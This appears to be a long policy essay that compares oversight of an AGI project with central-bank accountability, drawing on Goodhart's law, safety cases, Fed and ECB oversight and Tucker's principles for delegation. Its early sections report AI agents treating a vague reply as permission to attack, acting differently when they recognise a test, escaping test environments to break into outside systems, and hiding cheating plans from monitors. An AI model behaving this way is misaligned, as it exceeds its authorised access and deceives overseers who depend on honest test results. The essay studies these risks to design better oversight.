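Testers also have to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Reviewers might disagree about whether this was disobedience or the fault of the reply. People who collect prices for an inflation index rarely have to make such decisions.

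AISI thinks the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, had examined this problem with OpenAI a year earlier in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

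However, the model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers edited this reasoning to see whether the suspicion affected its behavior. The model took fewer covert actions when it thought it was in a test and more when it thought the situation was real. They also found that awareness of tests had risen during part of an ordinary OpenAI training run, before any training against covert actions.

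Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations that it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 8 per cent. If a later version recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent. The board would see a sixteenfold improvement, although the new version would be just as dangerous in real use.

Volkswagen exploited the same weakness by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Testers could similarly monitor AI models in real use, but a safety test is largely meant to catch a dangerous model before people use it.

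OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop a training run if the rate gets too high, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This works only while models write down their suspicions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's internal data and training records does not solve the problem. If so, the board will need better science as well as rules that force a company to disclose more.

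### Counting real incidents

Real-world incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, and several occurred in 2026. In July, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics.

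These incidents clearly affected policy. For example, OpenAI changed its training systems after the Hugging Face attack. But a count of incidents is a poor target, because it depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic disclosed its breaches after OpenAI disclosed its own. If these disclosures prompt other companies to search their records, the number of known incidents could rise while the models become safer. A board whose reputation depended on a low count would have a reason not to search for incidents.

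AISI also had an incident when it compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI said one possible cause was that it had given the agents live internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it. Anyone counting incidents would have to decide whether to attribute those actions to the model, the instructions or both.

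Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others. To encourage reporting, the regulator generally does not punish people for honest mistakes that they report promptly. An AGI project could send its reports to a similar outside body. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wants developers to count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would produce more data and reveal problems earlier.

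But a fall in the count would be ambiguous. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them.

### Goodhart's law

A good indicator often becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number itself. The idea comes from British monetary policy. In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England thought they had found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. They hoped to use it to control money growth, but the relationship broke down within a few years. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon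 it for control purposes".

At various times between 1973 and 1980, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The banks arranged more loans in forms that did not count as deposits, so the official figures showed restrained money growth while credit kept growing. When the penalties ended in June 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' accounts and the measured money supply jumped.

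Margaret Thatcher's government set a target of 7 to 11 per cent for money growth. Money grew by nearly 20 per cent, yet inflation fell from more than 20 per cent in 1980 to about 5 per cent in 1983. The money supply had become a bad guide to inflation. Britain later gave up on money targets and in 1992 began to target inflation directly.

An AGI board cannot make the same switch. Inflation is close to what the public cares about, and a central bank can observe it every month. A safety board cares about catastrophes and cannot wait for one to happen, so it has to rely on substitutes such as test scores.

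If the board's standing depended on those scores, the project could improve them without becoming safer. It could train models on problems that resemble the tests, drop a test that it considered unfair, or retest a model until it passed. Suppose a dangerous model has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each time it is tested. If the project tests it up to ten times, making small changes in between, the chance that it passes at least once is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because each new attempt looks like an effort to fix the problem.

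A limit on perplexity would invite the same kind of evasion as the penalties on British banks. A developer near the limit could put more effort into later stages of training, which raise a model's abilities without changing its perplexity.

The problem also occurs during training. Developers learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan to cheat. If they penalise reasoning that reveals such plans, the model may learn to cheat without revealing them. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training against this reasoning. A board should similarly protect some of its evidence by keeping certain tests secret and forbidding the project to use their results in training.

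### Safety cases as a mandate

A mandate could require an argument instead of a number. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context.

For example, a project might claim that its next training run cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory. It could support this with three narrower claims: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice an escape within minutes, and staff could then shut the model down. Each claim would need evidence, such as records of attempts to break out of the sandbox. Reviewers would look for gaps, and might ask whether the model used in those attempts was as capable as the one the project now wants to train.

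On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to produce safety cases before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

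Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and require the board's approval at each checkpoint, including before training begins and whenever a model gets access to new systems or data. The project would have to stop if the technical team could not make a convincing safety case. This would help when test results are unclear, as they often were when Anthropic tested whether a model had crossed a threshold. Unclear results can let work continue under a capability threshold, but under a safety case they mean that the project has not yet proved its claim.

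The quality of the result depends heavily on the reviewers. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which an official review in 2009 called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe and so treated the document as paperwork. An AI company that has spent billions on a model would have a much stronger motive to make the same assumption.

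A safety case can also omit a danger nobody has thought of. This is one of thezvi's objections to OpenAI's guidelines. He considers the guidelines a great improvement but doubts they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

The reviewers also face a dilemma about how strict to be. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Critics could reasonably say that requiring a full safety case therefore amounts to a ban. But if the reviewers accept a weaker argument whenever a strong one is impossible, the requirement will not stop the most dangerous systems.

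### What a board could copy from an inflation target

Imperfect measurements can still improve decisions. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. The company could see that the model had got worse without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. A board could likewise rely on several indicators, an outside evaluator and duties that an auditor can check.

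The board should publish the indicators separately instead of combining them into one index. Statisticians can weight a price index by how much households spend on items such as bread and rent. A safety index has no similar basis for its weights, because nobody knows how many small deceptions are as bad as one escape from a sandbox. Any weights would be a political choice, and they would let a project offset a dangerous result with good results elsewhere.

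The outside measurer would need more freedom than testers usually have now. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and its report needed OpenAI's approval. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo, deeper access to its work. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Whoever measures safety for an AGI board should be able to publish without the project's permission, just as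 the US statistical agency can publish inflation figures without the Fed's.

Process duties are the easiest part to enforce. An auditor can check whether the project tested the final version of a model, recorded staff objections and paused training when an urgent alert went unanswered. A project could do all this and still build something dangerous, so these duties should supplement evidence about the model, not replace it.

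The table applies this arrangement to the five properties that make an inflation target useful.

| Property of an inflation target | Could an AGI board reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same quantity | Partly: it could fix definitions in advance, but tests go out of date as models improve |
| New figures arrive every month | Yes for tests and incidents, no for catastrophes |
| Someone outside the board does the measuring | Yes, if the measurer has its own budget, full access and the right to publish |
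| Errors show early and can be corrected | Only for small failures that come before a large one |
| The board's instrument affects the result | Yes: it can halt training or release, but may never learn what the halt prevented |

The lack of early warning is the most serious gap. The Fed was late to react to inflation in 2021 but still brought it down, at a high cost to households. If an AGI board was late to react to a system that had escaped human control, it might be unable to recover. A central bank can also wait for next month's figures when the evidence is mixed. An AGI board's charter should therefore specify in advance which test results will stop the work, including results that the measurer cannot interpret.

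## How central banks are held to account

An inflation figure can show that a central bank has missed its target, but someone still has to ask why, judge the answer and decide whether there should be consequences. Congress does this for the Fed. The European Parliament questions the European Central Bank but can do little if it finds the answers unsatisfactory.

### What Congress can demand of the Fed

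The law requires the Fed's chair to testify before a committee of each chamber of Congress twice a year and submit a written report. Kevin Warsh first did so in July 2026. *Takeaways from Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh’s first congressional testimony* (Mena, 2026) reports that one Democrat asked him whether he worked for Trump. Warsh also promised to explain any change in policy on the Fed's $6.7 trillion of assets to the committee before making it. When a senator asked whether higher inflation would last, he replied that it would not be permanent "on my watch", according to Hindustan Times' *Inflation, AI and more*. Legislators can quote such promises back to him at later hearings. They can also subpoena documents and witnesses, but they cannot order the Fed to change an interest rate.

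The FOMC publishes its statement and each member's vote on the day of a meeting. Three weeks later it publishes minutes, which describe the range of views without identifying who held them. The full transcript follows after about five years. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare transcripts with statements and found more dissent in the transcripts.

The minutes also show disagreement that does not appear in the vote. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) tested whether this disagreement helps to predict economic growth. Adding it to a forecasting model that already used 123 public data series reduced the model's errors by 4 to 6 per cent. The committee's summary of the risks did not improve the forecasts. The result did not hold for one of the paper's other measures of disagreement, so it may depend on how researchers score the text.

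Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), can examine how the Fed manages its staff, contracts and bank supervision. A 1978 law forbids it to review the Fed's deliberations, decisions or actions on monetary policy. Critics, most famously the congressman Ron Paul, have tried for years to end this exemption. The Fed's defenders reply that without it, legislators could order an investigation after every unpopular rate rise. In 2010 Congress made a limited exception by telling the GAO to audit the Fed's emergency lending during the financial crisis. It also required the Fed to name the banks that borrow from it, after a delay of about two years.

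The Fed also has an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct. The Fed's chair appoints the inspector general, which creates a conflict of interest when the chair or a close colleague is under suspicion.

Congress controls most agencies partly through their budgets, but the Fed pays its costs from its own income, mainly interest on bonds. It normally sends the surplus to the Treasury. When its costs exceeded its income in 2022, it recorded the shortfall as an amount to recover from future profits and kept operating. Because it funds itself, the Fed also avoids the yearly budget hearings at which other agencies must justify their spending.

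### Hearings and judges in the euro area

The ECB's president answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament four times a year, about as often as the Fed's chair testifies to the two chambers of Congress combined. The Parliament cannot dismiss the president, cut the ECB's budget or change its mandate. It gives an opinion on nominees to the Executive Board, but national leaders can ignore that opinion. In October 2012 the Parliament voted against Yves Mersch because his appointment would leave the board with no women. The leaders appointed him a month later.

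Since 2015 the ECB has published an account of each monetary policy meeting about four weeks afterwards. It summarises the arguments but gives no names or individual votes, so outsiders cannot hold a particular governor responsible for a bad decision. The full records normally stay confidential for 30 years.

The ECB also pays its own costs, and the EU's Court of Auditors may examine only how efficiently it runs itself.

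Judges have more power over the ECB than over the Fed. The EU's Court of Justice can annul an ECB decision that exceeds the bank's legal powers, but it gives the ECB wide discretion on economic questions and looks mainly for obvious errors. American judges have dismissed lawsuits against the FOMC, partly because the people suing lacked legal standing.

### Override by law or treaty

*Override* is the power of a legislature or other principal to reverse a board's decision or change its mandate. Congress can override the Fed with an ordinary law. This requires a majority in both chambers, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the President's signature or enough votes to defeat a veto. Warsh acknowledged this power in July when he told the House that the Fed makes its choices under "the law that you've written for us" (Avcioglu, 2026, *Fed chair says central bank has 'no tolerance'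 for persistently high inflation*).

Changing the ECB's mandate requires a new treaty that all 27 EU countries ratify, including the six that don't use the euro. Some may need a referendum. Irish voters delayed the EU's last major treaty by rejecting it in 2008, then approved it in a second vote the following year. EU legislators can amend some technical parts of the ECB's statute more easily, but not the bank's goal or independence.

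The ECB is therefore harder to override than its main model, Germany's Bundesbank, was before the euro. The German parliament could have changed the Bundesbank's mandate by ordinary law. A poor answer at a hearing is also less risky for an ECB president than for a Fed chair, because Congress can rewrite the Fed's powers but the European Parliament cannot rewrite the ECB's.

There is a good argument for this arrangement. If a simple majority could change the ECB's goal, the large countries might do so during a debt crisis at the expense of the others. But the arrangement also makes a mistake in the treaty very hard to correct, even if most Europeans want to.

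### The German court's challenge

In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court tried to impose the scrutiny it thought the Court of Justice had failed to provide. The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the ECB and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds since 2015 to raise inflation. A group of German citizens argued that the programme went beyond monetary policy.

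The EU's Court of Justice approved the ECB's public sector bond-buying programme (PSPP) in 2018. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court called that ruling incomprehensible and refused to follow it. The German judges objected that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the programme's benefits against its effects on savers, house prices and failing companies, though they did not find that it had illegally financed governments. They gave the ECB's Governing Council three months to show this; otherwise, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

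The ECB did not want to answer to a national court, since it is subject only to EU law. Instead, the Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits at its June meeting and published an unusually full account of it. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament voted that the explanation was sufficient, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. The German court rejected an attempt to reopen the case in 2021.

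The judgment led the ECB to explain itself more fully. But it also gave one country's courts and parliament a special role in supervising a bank that then served 19 countries. Poland's prime minister, who was in a dispute with the EU over judges, welcomed the ruling. If every national court could reject decisions it disliked, the ECB could not run one policy for all its members. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government promised to respect the authority of EU law.

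### What publishing transcripts did to debate

More disclosure can also change what officials say. The best evidence comes from an unplanned change at the Fed. Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, most members learned that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

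Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) tested for this effect and for a more hopeful one, that members would prepare better if outsiders could judge their work. It compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after, using the 19 members who were serving at the time.

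A simple comparison could mislead, because the economy changed over those years and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues also compared members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations, so publication should affect them most. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, once said that a young, career-minded president "who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors less strongly.

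Their equation is:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η × experienceᵢₜ + φ × afterₜ × experienceᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is some feature of what member i said at meeting t, such as how many numbers the member quoted. The term α captures each member's usual habits, and δ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. Experience is the member's years at the Fed, η is its ordinary effect, and ε is the remaining variation. "After" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The main result is φ, which measures how much the response to publication changes with each extra year of experience.

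For numbers quoted in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by 4.2 more (20 × 0.21) than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. This difference is about half the average before publication, which was 8.3. The table gives the main results as percentages of the average before November 1993.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Change for members overall | Extra change for newcomers |
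|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the economy | Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% |
| Debate on interest rates | Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |
| Debate on interest rates | Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Debate on interest rates | Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Debate on interest rates | Estimated chance of not voicing dissent | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more and challenged their colleagues less. They also raised a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, but a narrower range in the debate on interest rates, where they respond to the chair.

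The evidence for better preparation is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found an extra rise of 48 per cent in how many figures newcomers quoted about the economy, almost the same as the real result. This effect was not statistically significant, and they attribute it to chance. Newcomers' use of data-related topics supports their interpretation, because it rose by an extra 24 per cent after the real change but did not rise after the false date. But newcomers could also have quoted more figures to look diligent.

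Hansen and colleagues judged the overall effect by measuring how well one member's topics predicted what others discussed later. By this measure, newcomers gained influence over other members, including Greenspan, so the researchers think the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They acknowledge that this does not prove interest-rate decisions improved. Ortiz and Rodrigo add that the disagreement recorded in the minutes halved after 1993, although what remained was about as informative about growth as before.

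The Bank of England kept some of the benefits of both private debate and published transcripts. Members of its interest-rate committee debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

### Who paid for two failures at the Fed

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made many stock trades of at least $1 million each in 2020, when the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed had traded in property investments while the Fed was buying mortgage bonds. Both said they had followed the rules, and both announced before the end of the month that they would leave. Rosengren cited his health. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice-chair, left in January 2022, about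 two weeks before his term was due to end, after reports about his trades.

The Fed then banned senior officials from buying individual shares and made them give 45 days' notice of most trades. The inspector general took until January 2024 to report on Kaplan and Rosengren. He found no breach of the law or the trading rules, but criticised the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The consequences came quickly, but mainly because journalists read the officials' financial disclosures. Congress could not dismiss the two Reserve Bank presidents, whom it had not confirmed. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, Conti-Brown's study also criticises the lack of transparency in how the Fed oversees these presidents. In 2024 the inspector general found that Raphael Bostic of the Atlanta Fed had broken the new rules, and he stayed in office until his term ended in February 2026.

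The inflation of 2021 to 2023 did far more damage, but no Fed official lost a job over it. Jerome Powell answered hostile questions in Congress, but the Senate confirmed him for a second term as chair by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, a day after official figures showed inflation at 8.3 per cent. Trump replaced him in 2026, but his complaint was that interest rates were too high, whereas the mistake in 2021 was to keep them too low. On its usual schedule, the Fed will not release its 2021 meeting transcripts until January 2027, eight months after Powell's time as chair ended.

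In 2020 the Fed decided to let inflation run moderately above 2 per cent after periods below it, and it dropped this approach in 2025. French Hill, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, blamed the 2020 strategy, the Fed's slow response and "irresponsible fiscal policy" for the inflation that followed. He also concedes in the committee's *Chairman Hill* (2026) that Congress has repeatedly used the Fed to make its deficits easier to finance.

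When several institutions share responsibility for a result, each can blame the others. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, argues that central bank independence encourages this, because elected governments give up control of monetary policy while central bankers can blame governments and markets for bad results. He quotes Milton Friedman, who had read every annual report of the Fed since 1913 and noticed that they described monetary policy as very powerful in good years and severely limited in bad ones.

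Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel argue in *The Myth of Independence* (2017) that Congress benefits from this confusion because legislators can blame the Fed for a recession instead of defending their own decisions. Binder and Spindel found that members of Congress propose more bills to change the Fed when the economy is weak. After a crisis, Congress has often given the Fed both more power and new duties to explain itself, as it did in 1935 and 2010. On this view, Congress has little reason to take back control of interest rates, because it would then have to answer for them. A legislature might likewise leave an AGI board alone until something went wrong.

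### Holding a secret project to account

Anyone can compare a Fed chair's testimony with the official inflation figures. An AGI project would have to keep many of the relevant facts secret, such as test results that explain how to make a weapon, so the public would depend on a few people allowed to see them.

The US Congress has used this arrangement for its spy agencies since the 1970s, with mixed results. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, learned of a secret surveillance programme. He told the vice-president in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate it properly, because he was not a technician or a lawyer and the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff. Ten years later Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the government collected data on millions of Americans. The director said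 no, which Wyden knew from secret briefings was wrong, but he could not say so. The public found out three months later through Edward Snowden's leaks.

A committee overseeing an AGI board would need its own technical staff, with the same security clearance as its members and direct access to test results. It would also need a workable way to make secret information public. For example, it could announce a danger without giving technical details if two thirds of its members agreed, including some from each main party.

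The table sets out four instruments that an AGI project could adapt from central banks and intelligence oversight.

| Instrument | What it reveals | To whom, and when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared legislative committee | Test results, incidents and the board's reasons | A few legislators and their staff, within days | Members may be unable to warn the public |
| Published votes | Who supported or opposed a decision | Everyone, on the same day | They hide doubts that members did not vote on |
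| Delayed transcripts | How members argued and what they knew | The committee after a month, the public after several years | They may come too late to prevent harm |
| Outside auditor | Whether the project gave the board complete and accurate evidence | The board and committee at once, the public in summary | It can miss a danger that nobody recorded |

Published votes would be useful even if the board had to keep its reasons secret. If the board voted four to three for a release, the public would know that three people who had seen the evidence objected. But publishing how each member voted exposes members to retaliation, so naming them is safe only if they have strong protection from removal. It would also be useful for the board to publish a short note, inspired by the Fed's minutes, on how many members had serious doubts, including those who voted with the majority.

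The board could handle transcripts as the Bank of England does. Members would first debate without a transcript, then state their reasons on the record before voting. Debating off the record should reduce conformity, but investigators might later want to know who raised a warning in that session, so any member could have the right to put a warning on the record. On the day of each meeting, the board could also publish a digital fingerprint of the transcript, a short code that would no longer match the text if anyone altered it.

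The US Government Accountability Office is not allowed to audit the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions, but an AGI project's auditor should be able to examine its safety decisions. The project's charter could require an audit of every release and every refusal to release on a fixed schedule, so that politicians could not choose which ones to investigate.

These checks would depend on one another more at an AGI project than they do at a central bank. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that even a secretive central bank can face tough questions and lose its leaders, because legislators can judge its results for themselves. Rost argues that if an AI system held power and its overseers could not assess its work, all three parts of accountability would weaken together. An AGI board would consist of people, but its overseers could face a similar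 problem if they did not understand the project's systems. They would be unable to interpret the transcripts, question the board effectively or know when it deserved a penalty.

The overseers also need some power to act. The Fed pays for both its board and the work the board controls from the same income, so Congress cannot put financial pressure on either. An AGI project could fund the two separately. The board and its auditor would receive a fixed income that no one could cut in a dispute, while the legislature would approve the project's spending on computing power each year. A private project that earned its own revenue would escape this control unless the law required a yearly licence for its largest training runs.

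Override would need to work faster than it does at the Fed or the ECB, because a new law can take months and a treaty years, while a project could release a system in a day. But a government that could quickly overrule a halt would have little reason to respect the board, so the charter could make it easier to block a release than to allow one the board had refused. The cleared committee could suspend a release for 30 days by majority vote, while overruling the board's refusal would take a full act of the legislature.

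## When power may be given to unelected officials

Before a legislature can oversee a board, it has to decide which powers to give it. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* quotes Alan Blinder's observation that many democracies have independent central banks, but all of them leave taxes to elected politicians. Decisions about taxes and interest rates both need experts, and politicians can misuse both before an election, so something else must explain why these democracies delegate interest rates but not taxes.

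In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed a test he calls the Principles for Delegation. His subject is *legitimacy*, which an institution has when the people subject to its power accept that power as rightful. Voters can remove a government after a policy failure and still trust the system, but they cannot vote out a central banker. Tucker therefore expects failures by unelected officials to erode that trust unless the officials hold power on principles the public understands.

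### The conditions for delegation

Tucker does not think expertise justifies independence, because experts can publish their advice and let a minister decide. The better reason is a commitment problem. But most of government has commitment problems, including tax policy, so he adds other conditions. Money and Banking reprints the full list. After wide public debate, a legislature may give a task to an insulated agency only if:

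1. it can specify the goal;
2. the public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. there is a commitment problem to solve;
4. people confidently expect the agency's instruments to work, and experts outside the agency can judge its performance;
5. the agency will not make big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift political power;
6. the legislature can oversee both the agency's conduct and the arrangement itself;
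7. society can reward the officials with esteem for achieving the goal.

Taxes fail the fifth condition, since deciding who pays is most of what tax policy does.

As Tucker (2022) points out in *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes*, the economic theory does not explain why an appointed official would stick to the goal. The condition about esteem fills this gap with an idea he borrows from the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini. Politicians want votes, but an official may care more about a reputation for doing the job well. This incentive fails in a country where only wealth or closeness to the ruler brings prestige. It also works badly when officials have several ways to win admiration. A central banker whom the public admires for fighting climate change may not care much about criticism over inflation, so Tucker wants central banks to have as few tasks as possible.

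His design rules cover purpose, procedures, operating principles, transparency and emergencies. The legislature should set an objective that outsiders can monitor, and rank the objectives if there are several. Members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint a committee of allies. The agency should publish how it plans to use its discretion, along with enough data for others to check its forecasts. It should not restrict people's freedom more than its goal requires.

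The law should settle in advance what happens when the agency reaches the limits of its powers in an emergency. Only elected politicians may extend those powers. Officials should also try to consult politicians before using an existing power in a way that nobody foresaw.

### Interest rates come closest to a clear pass

Interest-rate policy meets most of the conditions easily. It has a numerical goal, most people dislike high inflation, and many economists outside the central bank can criticise its decisions. The commitment problem looked less pressing in 2017, when inflation was low. That year, Lawrence Summers told Tucker that independence might no longer be justified in its current form. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to cut rates enough after 2008, because savers vote. The inflation of 2021 has since weakened Summers's objection.

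The harder question is whether setting interest rates involves big choices about distribution. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, argues that it does and that central banks therefore fail the test. A rate rise lowers inflation partly by putting people out of work, and it moves money from borrowers to banks. She grants that the test allows such effects if the mandate specifies how officials should handle them, but says that mandates rarely do.

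According to Morris, Tucker argues that central banks became independent when economists thought there was no lasting trade-off between inflation and jobs, so politicians had little to decide. Tucker admits that the distributional effects worry people, and wants elected governments to measure them and offset them through taxes and spending.

Morris is right that rate rises leave some people worse off, but a committee that sets one rate for the whole economy cannot pick which households gain. Setting interest rates therefore comes closer than setting taxes to meeting the test for giving power to unelected officials. The ECB and the Bank of England meet it more easily than the Fed, because the Fed's mandate does not rank jobs and stable prices.

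Morris would keep an override for elected officials, as Australia does. The Australian treasurer can ask the cabinet to overrule the central bank, but the government must then accept responsibility and put both sides' arguments before parliament. This fits Tucker's rule that any override should be written into law and used in public. No government has used the power, though Paul Keating once threatened to because he wanted higher rates. A recent attempt to abolish it failed.

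### Bond purchases and crisis lending

When short-term interest rates are already near zero, a central bank can lower long-term rates by creating money to buy bonds, which is called quantitative easing. Tucker explains that buying government bonds only replaces one kind of government debt with another. But if the bank buys private debt, unelected officials are choosing new risks for the state to take on.

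Katz and Miran criticize the Fed for still buying mortgage-backed bonds in 2022, after house prices had risen by 20 per cent in a year. Helping home buyers instead of other borrowers is a choice about distribution that Congress did not make.

Even purchases of government bonds help people who own assets. Van 't Klooster cites a Bank of England study estimating that easier policy made the poorest tenth of British households £3,000 richer on average and the richest tenth £350,000 richer. These figures include the effect of interest rate cuts, and the gains were broadly similar as a percentage of what each group already had. Tucker wants elected politicians to answer questions such as whether that is fair. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), he proposes that central banks keep their purchases as small and simple as their goals allow, and that legislators settle any major distributional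 effects in advance.

Giving unelected officials the power to lend in a crisis is doubtful for a similar reason. A sound bank can collapse if all its depositors want their money at once, and a central bank can prevent this by lending to it. But when officials choose which firms to rescue, they favour some over others. Tucker would forbid loans to firms that the central bank knows, or should know, are fundamentally insolvent. In the United States, the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's permission since 2010 to set up an emergency lending programme. According to Katz and Miran, the Fed then decides who can borrow and at what price, so it may have to judge whether student loans deserve better terms than car loans.

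Elected governments often push central banks into these doubtful areas. In an example from Tucker, a minister and a central banker agree after an economic shock that both should act. After the central banker leaves, the minister's advisers list the political drawbacks of new spending. They add that if the government does nothing, the central bank's mandate will require the bank to do more. The minister waits, so the central bank stretches its powers.

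### The objection that monetary policy is never neutral

Van 't Klooster rejects the view that legislators choose the goals and officials merely find the means. A central bank usually turns "price stability" into a numerical target, chooses its instruments, sets the interest rate, and decides which assets to buy or accept as security for loans. He thinks only setting the rate looks much like technical work, and even that needs judgement. Buying assets in proportion to the market favours polluting industries if investors already favour them, though it sounds neutral.

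Morris insists that how much discretion officials get should be decided democratically. He does not conclude that elected politicians should set interest rates, since legislators cannot foresee every choice and private bankers also decide who gets credit without being elected. He notes that central banks tend to follow the political mood. Days after Joe Biden's election, for example, the Fed announced that it would join an international climate network. Citing the political theorist Leah Downey, Morris doubts that such moves are legitimate without formal authorisation. According to him, Downey proposes that governments regularly review the terms of delegation.

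A legislature could use a review to punish an unpopular rate rise, which would bring back the commitment problem. A fixed timetable reduces this danger. Canada's government and central bank renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years, so ministers can reconsider the target without interfering in the next interest rate decision. Tucker shares much of van 't Klooster's worry about discretion, but his remedy is a tighter mandate, which would leave less to reauthorise.

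### The objection that independence protects mistakes

Katz and Miran argue that independence now shields officials who make serious errors. They say that none of the people appointed to senior Fed posts between 2021 and early 2024 had a record of predicting inflation reasonably well. They also object that no elected body approved the Fed's 2020 strategy on inflation.

Their plan would also make governors removable at will, limit them to a single eight-year term, and bar them from executive branch jobs for four years afterwards. All the Reserve Bank presidents would vote, outnumbering the governors 12 to 7.

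This counterweight is weaker than it looks, because the President could also dismiss the Reserve Bank presidents at will, and their replacements would need approval from a Board he controlled. If all seven governors obeyed him, he would need only three more votes for a majority of the 19.

At-will removal also probably would not have punished the mistake of 2021. Biden's administration shared the expectation that inflation would be temporary, and he nominated Jerome Powell for a second term that November. A president will reliably dismiss officials for disobedience, but will often share their errors. Tucker adds a constitutional objection. Unexpected inflation reduces the real value of government debt, so it works like a tax. A president who controlled the money supply could impose this tax without asking the legislature.

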